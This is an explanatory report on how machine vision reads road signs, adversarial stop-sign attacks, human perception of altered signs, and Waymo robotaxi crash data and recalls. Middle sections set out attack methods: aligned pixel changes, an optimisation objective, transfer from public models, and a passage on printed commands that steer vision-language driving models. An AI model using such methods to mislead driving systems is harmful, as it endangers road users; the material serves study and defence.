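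CLIP coped well with foreign designs. When the team left out Poland instead of Germany, CLIP scored 97.2% on the Polish signs and ResNet50 scored 84.6%. The team sorted the Polish signs into its existing list of classes, so this tested unfamiliar designs more than unfamiliar meanings.

Larger models can identify many signs without special training. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about 220 kinds of American road sign, shown in a driving simulator at different distances, at different times of day and in different weather. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about 94% right, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5 did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with more similar ones, such as other speed limits for a speed limit sign, GPT-4o's score fell to 79.4%, so its first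 result had depended partly on how easy the wrong options were to rule out. On 1,303 photographs of real roads, it scored 84.7%.

These signs were rare in driving data, but GPT-4o's training data may have included them. Wei and colleagues point out that models trained on the open web may have had access to driver's handbooks and practice tests. An engineer can check whether a sign is among a classifier's 43 classes, but nobody outside the company can easily check what a model like GPT-4o was trained on. A high score on rare signs therefore doesn't establish that it can read a new one.

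*SignReasoner* (2026) tested other models, all open and without extra training, on complex signs such as those that give directions or assign lanes. The best, InternVL3-78B, scored 68.0% at describing the signs, and a version about a tenth of its size scored 54.1%. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which covers six countries, includes an example in which InternVL3 answered a question about school warning signs in Japan, Britain, India and China. It identified every country correctly from clues such as Japanese writing and Indian auto-rickshaws, but it assumed each time that the sign would be a yellow diamond and got the answer wrong in Britain, India and China. This single example can't show how often such errors happen, but the model evidently had the information it needed to rule out the yellow diamond and didn't use it.

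One remedy is to let the model look up the sign. In *SignRAG* (2025), Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues have a vision-language model describe the sign in words. A search program then finds the reference designs with the most similar descriptions, and a language model chooses among them. The team tested the method on 303 regulatory signs from Ohio's official manual. When a road authority introduces a new sign, engineers can add its design to the collection without retraining the models. The method helps less with a sign that a road crew has just painted, because it isn't in any manual.

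These models are hard to compare with people. Wei and colleagues state that trained humans can get 100% on their questions, but a person who has just studied the handbook is a different standard from a driver stopped at a Polish petrol station. The Polish drivers also chose from more options, and their signs were newer. GPT-4o's 79.4% is far above the Polish drivers' scores, but a fair comparison would have to test both on the same new signs. The models also change quickly, so each score applies only to the version tested.

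### Reading a sign and acting on it

A driver who reads the grounding sign correctly still has to decide whether it applies to her vehicle. In a hatchback she can drive on, but in a low-loader she may have to find another route. The classifier's wrong answer, "bumpy road", might make an automated hatchback slow down a little, which would do no harm, but it could leave an automated low-loader stuck on a level crossing.

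A model can also know a rule but fail to apply it to a scene. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o written questions about right of way and lane choice, together with relevant passages from driver's handbooks, and it answered 97.3% correctly. When it had to judge right of way from pictures of junctions, it scored between 50.5% and 60.4%, depending on the type of junction and the camera angle. The handbook passages account for some of the gap, but the picture questions also required the model to work out where each car was and which had priority. A much smaller model, Mini-InternVL, scored about 26% on the junction pictures before training on such questions and between 74% and 87% afterwards.

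*OmniTraffic* (2026) tested people and models on whole traffic scenes, not only signs. Ten people without special expertise averaged 92.9%, while the best of eleven models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored 72.4%. The gap was widest on questions about how a scene develops over space and time. Results were mixed on questions about what to decide. The human sample was small and 12 of the 14 scenarios were simulated, but the people and models were tested on the same material.

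*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) evaluates what a simulated car does, whereas the previous tests only check answers. It adds separate detectors for traffic lights and signs to two driving systems based on language models. The detectors pass on their findings as text. The simulator's scoring system multiplies a car's score by a penalty factor for every collision or ignored sign. If the factor for an ignored stop sign were 0.8, a car that recognised every sign but failed to stop at two stop signs would keep only 64% of its score.

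Some instructions on the road come from gestures rather than signs. A police officer's raised hand can overrule a green light, and people wave each other through at junctions. Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested vision-language models on such gestures without training them for the task. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the expert baseline. F1 combines the share of gestures of each kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that kind, and a perfect score is 1.

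## Stop signs altered to fool a machine

Nobody had tampered with the signs in the tests so far, and machines misread them because they were blurred, rare or new. Someone can also change a sign on purpose. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a machine gets it wrong, usually while people still read it correctly. It can be a photograph, a real object in front of a camera or, for a Go program, a sequence of moves. A stop sign with something stuck on it is still familiar to a driver, but it may be unlike anything in a classifier's training data, even if most of the image's pixels haven't changed.

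### How small changes add up

A simplified example is a classifier that chooses between "stop" and "speed limit 45". Its input is a picture of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is above zero, it outputs "stop". In this example, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and a clear photograph of a stop sign gives a total of 2, which softmax converts to 88% confidence.

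An attacker could now lower every number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. On a screen with 256 levels of brightness, that is a change of two or three levels, which few people would notice. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 3.07, to −1.07. The classifier then labels the image "speed limit 45" with about 74% confidence.

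Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.001 × √3,072, or 0.06, which would not change the answer. Aligned changes shift the total about 55 times as much, and this factor grows with the number of pixels. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify one that looks clean.

A real network is more complicated than a single weighted sum, but a ReLU network behaves like one within each of its linear regions, so the same arithmetic roughly holds for small changes to the input.

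The direction in which to push each pixel comes from the same calculus that engineers use in training. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, describe the symmetry. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller, and an attacker adjusts the picture to make it larger. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has a slightly different aim, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, write for a single picture as

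minimise λ × size(δ) + loss(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the original picture, δ is the alteration, f is the classifier and y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The first term keeps the alteration small. The second shrinks as the classifier gives more probability to y*. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

Calculating the alteration directly requires the classifier's parameters, which a car company doesn't publish. Attackers can instead calculate it using a public model and hope that it also fools the car's. This sometimes works because models trained on the same task often have similar boundaries between classes.

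### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

The arithmetic explains how a small alteration can change a network's answer, but not why training produces weights that make this so easy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a reason. Training rewards a network for using anything in the pictures that helps predict the label. Some of those things are visible to people, such as a cat's ears. Others may be faint patterns that occur more often in pictures of cats but that people don't notice or wouldn't count as part of a cat. A network that relies on both will be accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can change its answer by altering the faint patterns and leaving the ears as they are.

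In their main experiment, they slightly altered each training picture so that an existing network misclassified it, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The dogs marked as cats must therefore have contained something that helps to identify real cats, most likely in the alterations. If different networks pick up the same faint patterns, that would also explain why an alteration made for one network often fools another.

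Other researchers objected that the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network but didn't help a new network learn anything useful about the classes, so at least some adversarial examples are just flaws in one network. Gabriel Goh found that in one of the two versions of the relabelling experiment, traces of features that people do use could account for part of the learning. The other version was less open to this objection. The experiment therefore supports a claim about only some adversarial examples, and nobody has shown what share.

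If a misread picture lies close to almost every photograph, why do classifiers score so well on tests? Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) give the usual answer in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*: such pictures must make up a tiny share of all the pictures a camera would produce. An optimising program can find one close to an ordinary photograph, but the photograph is almost never one itself. High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore gives little assurance about altered ones.

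People and machines also make different mistakes on unaltered pictures. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports that these differences are consistent, even for models with better overall accuracy than people. In the German contest, too, the committee and the best person mostly failed on different pictures.

### The sticker experiment

A change of two brightness levels is no use on a real road sign, because a camera may not pick it up. Distance, viewing angle and light also vary as a car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues wanted to know whether an alteration could still work under these conditions. Their alteration was plainly visible but looked like the graffiti that drivers are used to ignoring. The weighted-sum principle still applied, with fewer and larger changes.

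The researchers built two sign classifiers. One was trained on American signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. The other was trained mainly on the German benchmark and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers then photographed altered stop signs from set distances and angles, and filmed them from a moving car.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier give the wrong answer the team had chosen in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames. The second classifier did so in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. A printed poster covering the whole sign fooled the first classifier in every test. The method also worked on objects other than road signs, and a single sticker made a standard image network label a microwave oven as a phone.

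These results made the altered stop sign the best-known example of its kind, but the conditions favoured the attackers, who had full access to both classifiers. Neither classifier was especially accurate, and the second made roughly eight times as many errors on its test pictures as the committee had made on the German benchmark in 2011. Successive video frames also look much alike, so fooling a classifier on 84.8% of frames does not imply an 84.8% chance of fooling a car that drives past.

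The biggest limitation was that each classifier received a picture already cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, as in the German contest. A car needs a *detector*, which searches the whole scene, draws a box around anything that might be a sign, and then labels the box. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original team's pictures and videos. Both detected every altered stop sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

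Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons. A neat crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so an alteration has to work under less varied conditions. Detectors can't place their boxes very accurately, so the alteration appears in a slightly different position each time. Detectors also use more pixels than the small classifiers did, and may use the sign's surroundings too. The team didn't test these explanations separately, but any of them would make the classifier's results a poor guide to how a car would respond.

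They also claimed that no evidence existed of a physical alteration that could fool a detector. That claim was soon out of date, because Eykholt and colleagues reported that they had extended their method to fool the YOLO detector. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a car that people can buy.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. All four had a system that reads signs and displays them to the driver. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car produced which result.

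They tested alterations meant to hide a sign so that the car would not display it. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs (one car could read both), which made five pairs of car and sign. The team reproduced three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and used each with two public detectors to make six altered versions of each sign. They did three drives for each of the 30 combinations of car and altered sign.

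The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive. They also displayed the altered sign on every drive in 28 of the 30 combinations, and on none of the three drives in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models the attackers had no access to.

Both successes involved the same car and its stop-sign function. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had originally fooled unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time. The method with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. Results on research models were therefore a poor guide to which alterations would work on the road. The two successes still matter because the car failed to detect the altered sign on every attempt, so a driver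 who relied on it to point out stop signs could have missed one.

The team probably reproduced the methods adequately. On research models, its versions had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

Other limits are more serious. Wang and colleagues tested the cars on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. With three drives per combination, they couldn't distinguish an alteration that never works from one that works one time in ten. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, so "at least" is too strong. The tests also measured only whether a car displayed a sign, not whether it would stop.

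### How a car's memory changes the odds

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, and kept it in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

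| Car | Sign | Altered versions that hid the sign | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

For a car with such a memory, one correct detection is enough. An alteration that hides a sign has to work at every moment of the approach, whereas a pattern that makes the car detect a sign where there is none has to work only once. If the car has m separate chances to detect something, and the chances are independent, then

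chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − y)^m

where x is the chance that hiding works at a given moment, and y is the chance that a false sign appears at a given moment. With x at 90% and y at 10%, the attacker who hides signs seems to have a far better method. After enough moments, the order is reversed.

| Chances to detect the sign | Hiding works at 90% per moment | False sign appears at 10% per moment |
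|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

A slower car has more chances to detect the sign. Each car in the test started about 50 metres from the sign, which takes about 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph. Since the cars could memorise a sign within a second, they had perhaps 20 chances. At 35 mph, the same distance takes about three seconds. Wang and colleagues consider two to five chances realistic at normal speeds, so hiding a sign may be easier on a road than it was in the car park.

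An average over the whole approach can conceal this effect. When Wang and colleagues tested the method of Eykholt and colleagues on a model whose details the attacker knew, it hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres away. Using their formula for memory and assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph, the team estimated that the method would hide the sign for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time. For the method that had hidden the sign in 87.1% of frames, the estimate was 45.1%. The team calculated both estimates from measured frames and did not test them by driving.

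Memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance. C1 had no memory and still displayed the stop sign on every drive, while C2 had memory and was the only car fooled by any alteration. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because consecutive frames are nearly the same and a pattern that fools a detector in one will often fool it in the next. Each of the 30 combinations gave the same result on all three drives, which suggests that success depended mostly on the match between pattern and car. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the public detectors for most patterns to work on them.

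The prediction about false signs has some support. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 97% of tests, patterns resembling ordinary logos or graffiti made the systems of two production brands detect signs that weren't there. The low success rate of attacks that hide signs is therefore weak evidence that a car can resist false ones. A false stop sign could make an automated car brake in fast traffic, and a driver behind it who saw only an advertisement would have no reason to expect the car to brake.

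### Whether people read altered signs correctly

Researchers in this field assume that people can read the altered signs, and anyone who sees the stop sign with stickers on it will probably agree. The measured evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In a 2022 survey by Garcia and colleagues, 205 people, most of them young and recruited through Old Dominion University in Virginia, saw an ordinary stop sign and one covered with a multicoloured pattern. They rated how strongly they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.96 for the ordinary sign and 4.92 for the altered one.

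A study with a larger set of signs found the same result. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 166 people eleven kinds of sign, each in its original form, with an almost invisible alteration, with a visible alteration, and with its pixels scrambled. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they and "current AI technology" would classify the signs. The two ratings together averaged 6.16 for both the originals and the almost invisible alterations, 6.15 for the visible alterations, and 2.54 for the scrambled pictures.

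But each statement in these tests named the correct sign, so people only had to agree that a picture of a stop sign showed a stop sign. They did this at a computer with no time limit. An earlier conference abstract, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), describes the same four kinds of picture and reports that people identified the altered signs about as accurately as the originals. A more demanding test would have people name the sign themselves after a brief look, as they might have to when driving at 50 mph in the rain.

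The surveys also asked what people expected of the machine. In 2022, the average rating for whether current AI would recognise the stop sign fell from 4.50 to 4.15 out of 5 when the sign was altered. People expected the machine to have slightly more trouble than they did. In the 2025 study, participants rated themselves slightly above the machine across all the pictures (5.33 against 5.18), and the difference didn't depend significantly on the kind of alteration. Garcia and colleagues conclude from both surveys that people overestimate the machine and may trust it too much.

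The size of the overestimate depends on the machine, and neither survey tested one. Both used a 0% recognition rate for the visibly altered signs, taken from the work of Eykholt and colleagues, and that figure came from small classifiers that received cropped pictures. The detectors that Lu and colleagues tested read the same altered stop signs well, and in the car park most alterations had no effect on production cars. Of the two cars that read stop signs, C1 recognised all six altered versions and C2 recognised four, so for these cars an optimistic answer was closer to the truth than 0%.

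Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 American car owners about an altered stop sign and a road patch that looked like dirt and could make a self-driving car lose track of its lane. People gave both altered scenes lower ratings than the clean ones, and rated the self-driving car below human drivers. Even so, their average rating of the car on altered scenes was above 4, the middle of the 7-point scale. They were more optimistic about the road patch than about the stop sign.

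Each person then watched a video of a simulated car failing in one of the two scenes. In one video, the car overshot the stop sign, and in the other it veered across the road into a truck. People wanted to take over in both, but they didn't think anyone had caused the failure on purpose. Some attributed the dark patch to ice or water, a sensible guess because drivers often encounter wet roads and almost never encounter sabotage. The broad experience that helps people with unfamiliar signs misled them here about the cause.

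### Small changes that sway people

People are not completely immune to these alterations. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures to fool several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people choose wrongly between two classes more often. With so little time, they could hardly take a second look or think about what they had seen.

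Later experiments removed the time limit. Researchers made two altered versions of a picture that a model classified as a vase, so that the model classified one as a cat and the other as a truck (Google DeepMind, 2024). They showed people both versions and asked which was more like a cat. Both still look like a vase to a person, so someone unaffected by the alterations would pick each version half the time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

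This is evidence against the idea that the patterns mean nothing at all to people. Some of them evidently contain something cat-like that human vision also picks up. But people were only slightly more likely to choose "cat" when forced to pick an answer, and nobody in the experiment mistook the vase for a cat, while the model changed its answer outright. For road signs, the result suggests only that a brief glance at an altered sign might be a little less reliable than a long look, a difference the Old Dominion surveys could not have detected.

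### Printed words that mislead a model

Vision-language models can be fooled by plainly visible text. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from pictures paired with captions, and words that appear in a picture often describe what it shows. Relying on those words usually works, but here it led to a mistake that no person would make.

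A model that helps to drive can also take printed words as instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) placed signs with misleading commands in view of vision-language models that controlled simulated cars and drones, and also tested a small robotic vehicle. The models often acted on the commands. The machine and the driver see different things on an altered stop sign, but both can read these commands and have to judge whether to obey them.

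The same ability makes such a model promising for the hand-painted board reading "Road gone, use field". A classifier with a fixed list of signs can't follow that board, and for the same reason a false command can't redirect the classifier. A model that can follow the board needs a way to tell a road crew's message from a prankster's. The driver can judge by the tyre tracks, the open gate and the missing road. She can be fooled too, since people do follow fake diversion signs, but she probably wouldn't turn into a field because of words on a passer-by's T-shirt.

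### Worn and damaged signs

Most damage to stop signs isn't meant to fool a machine. Signs fade, rust, collect snow and get hit by lorries. People also put stickers on them, including one mentioned by Garcia and colleagues that makes the sign read "Stop Eating Animals". The effects of scattered dirt mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, which suggests that dirt should do much less harm than a designed pattern of the same size. Garcia and colleagues nevertheless call it an open question why machines withstand random noise but not designed changes, and how this relates to human vision.

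Real wear is often far from random, though. Fading weakens all the red at once, and a patch of mud can cover the one stroke that separates a 3 from an 8. In the German contest, glare and graffiti led the committee to misread some signs that people read easily. People can recognise a stop sign by its eight sides when the paint has gone, or remember that the junction had one yesterday. When mud covers the digit, the driver can't read it either and has to infer the limit from the kind of road.

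Whether a car's memory helps also depends on why the sign is hard to detect. Glare may obscure the sign at 40 metres and be gone at 20, and then one clear detection is enough. A faded sign stays faded throughout the approach, so if the fading makes the detector miss it at first, the detector will probably keep missing it, and having 20 chances to detect it is little better than having one.

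## Robotaxis in ordinary traffic and in exceptional situations

A *robotaxi* carries passengers with no human driver to correct mistakes such as a misread sign, so its road record tests the whole job of driving. Waymo's record is the best documented. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. An independent institute has compared its crashes with those of human drivers, and American law requires it to describe safety defects in public filings. In ordinary traffic, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But in 2025 and 2026, its cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and in one case kept driving towards flood water that their sensors had detected.

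### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, published its comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the robotaxis' crashes from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes the reduction

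1 − 1.28/4.06 = 68%

Some press reports give a smaller reduction in crashes. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives "roughly 65 percent" and places the crashes in "last year", although the data end in 2024. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is about 68% fewer. Chance alone could easily have made Waymo's count 50 or 80, which would put the reduction between about 61% and 75%, so the three-point difference matters little in practice.

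The figure of 64 depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. For most of this period, robotaxi companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes, and a third of those that cause injuries, unreported. The researchers therefore kept only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, they kept 22%.

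They may have discarded too many driverless Waymo crashes, but even if they had wrongly dropped as many as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be about 37% below the human one. Many people also fail to report crashes that they should, so the human rate is probably too low, which would understate Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes are reported to the police. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But a statewide gap in the data can't explain why San Francisco and Los Angeles differ so much, since both are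 in California.

Waymo's own comparison found 79% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, and IIHS found 81% fewer, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two analyses cover largely the same miles, so their agreement supports the method more than it adds new evidence. IIHS also depended on Waymo for the mileage data, which the company provides voluntarily and its competitors don't provide at all. For serious injuries, Waymo now claims a reduction of about 94%.

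The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits. Robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure, which makes the injury figures look better but doesn't affect the 68%. Waymo's driverless cars also didn't use freeways during the study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The study therefore provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo later had the most trouble.

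### Failings that a machine doesn't have

The human average includes drivers who are impaired, drowsy or inattentive, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, cited these problems when he explained the result. Computers don't have them, and the details of the study fit this explanation. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Both types of crash are typical of drivers who have stopped watching the road.

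Alertness probably explains only part of Waymo's reduction. An earlier IIHS analysis, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that more accurate perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third of crashes, and that automated cars would need specific programming to avoid the rest. Waymo's reduction is about twice the estimated third. The two figures are rough and cover different sets of crashes, but together they suggest that the cars also benefit from driving cautiously.

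The comparison with average drivers does not show how a robotaxi would do against a sober, rested and attentive driver. That would be a stricter standard, and the relevant one for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend.

### Trouble that never becomes a crash

Crash counts don't include incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or drives through a police cordon without hitting anything. SFist (2026), summarising a CNN investigation, reports that San Francisco often sends police officers to help stalled robotaxis, and that city leaders in Austin say Waymo's cars have obstructed emergency operations. According to an opinion article in Streetsblog USA, NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The article argues that a robotaxi can be safer than people overall and still cause a serious problem in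 an unusual situation, and that regulators should test for both.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles and not overreact to a viral video. He has a point about videos, because people rarely film the thousands of uneventful rides. But an average over mostly ordinary miles depends on the mix of cases and can hide a high failure rate in rare ones.

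The recall filings give a better view of those rare cases. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA, even if the remedy is a software update and the cars never leave the road. Waymo's reports are the company's own account of what went wrong, but they are detailed enough to examine whether, in each fault, the software failed to detect something, misinterpreted it, or detected it correctly and gave something else more weight.

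### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, Waymo traces this to a conflict between two sensible rules, one for waiting for the bus and another for staying out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles.

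The two rules had not caused this problem until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicted what other road users would do next. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. Waymo knows of 12 resulting police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

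The car detected the school bus but wrongly predicted that it needed room to move, even though its stop arm was out. The car then put the rule about blocking above the rule about waiting. A human driver knows why the bus has stopped and would be unlikely to drive past to make room for it. School buses are common in American cities, so rarity explains little of this failure. The car failed because an update had changed how the two rules interacted.

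Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often they do so, but the company gives no figure in its filing.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Because of a defect, 3,791 cars might slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop.

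The car slowed for the water, so its perception worked at least in part. Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards, such as gravel or an object that may be a plastic bag, but not to deep water, which can sweep away even a slow car. Stopping would have delayed the trip by a few minutes if the water had turned out to be shallow, whereas driving on risked losing the car. A human driver can't see how deep the water is either, but she can compare it with a kerb or a fence post, watch the car in front, or turn round because she doesn't know. Some drivers get this wrong and end up in the water, so people have useful knowledge here but don't always act on it.

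Waymo responded the same day by using weather rules and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood but don't change how it responds to one. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

### Cones and closed ramps

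The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo describes two rather different sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that the road authority had planned, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. According to Waymo, the cars "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean that the software failed to detect them or that it detected them but didn't connect them with the ramp. A human driver might miss such a sign too, but would have other clues, such as barrels, work lights and the absence of other cars on the ramp.

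On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, the software would have had the wrong priorities. If it counts only the risk of hitting another vehicle, it may rate an empty lane beyond the cones as safer than merging near fast traffic. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). His description suggests that the car was responding to competing demands, but one passenger's impression can't establish which cause was at work.

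A human driver who sees a lane closed off by traffic cones knows that people may be working in it and won't expect a car. The driver therefore understands that the empty lane is more dangerous than the crowded one, even though nothing in view is about to hit the car.

Thirteen cars made these mistakes on only three days, which shows another difference between a fleet and a population of human drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the driver behind often reads it correctly, but cars that run the same software tend to respond to the same layout in the same way. A closure that misleads one of them may therefore mislead every one that arrives that night.

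### A police road block that moves

California's highway police sometimes hold back traffic with a moving road block called a traffic break. Patrol cars with flashing lights drive slowly across the lanes in front of the traffic so nobody passes, and other officers use the gap ahead to clear debris or reach a crash.

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car came up behind such a break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. Potter describes a video of the incident in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and tried to get past. An officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the car then stayed in line with the other traffic.

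The Waymo robotaxi presumably detected the patrol cars, since it was steering around them, but it did not recognize that they were there to stop it. This looks like a failure of interpretation. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow or stationary vehicles with free space alongside, which a car would normally pass.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California, and that the first one confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, because an officer who swerves across the road with flashing lights presumably doesn't want anyone to pass. He had no rule for the situation, but he worked out what the officer was trying to do, much as the driver in front of the painted board could work out what the road crew wanted.

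### The crash of 8 May

One of these faults led to a collision. Waymo described it to NHTSA in November in recall 26E087000, which covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts the filing. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report from Austin that NHTSA received in May. It very probably concerns the same event, although the day is redacted in the public copy. If so, the two accounts fit together as follows.

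At about ten in the morning, the robotaxi was heading west in the right-hand lane when it came to a junction where police officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled it to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When that traffic had passed, the junction looked clear, and the robotaxi moved forward. Meanwhile, an officer had waved on a southbound passenger car, which emerged from behind a large obstruction. The robotaxi slowed to give way, but the front left of the other car struck its front right. The robotaxi was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing.

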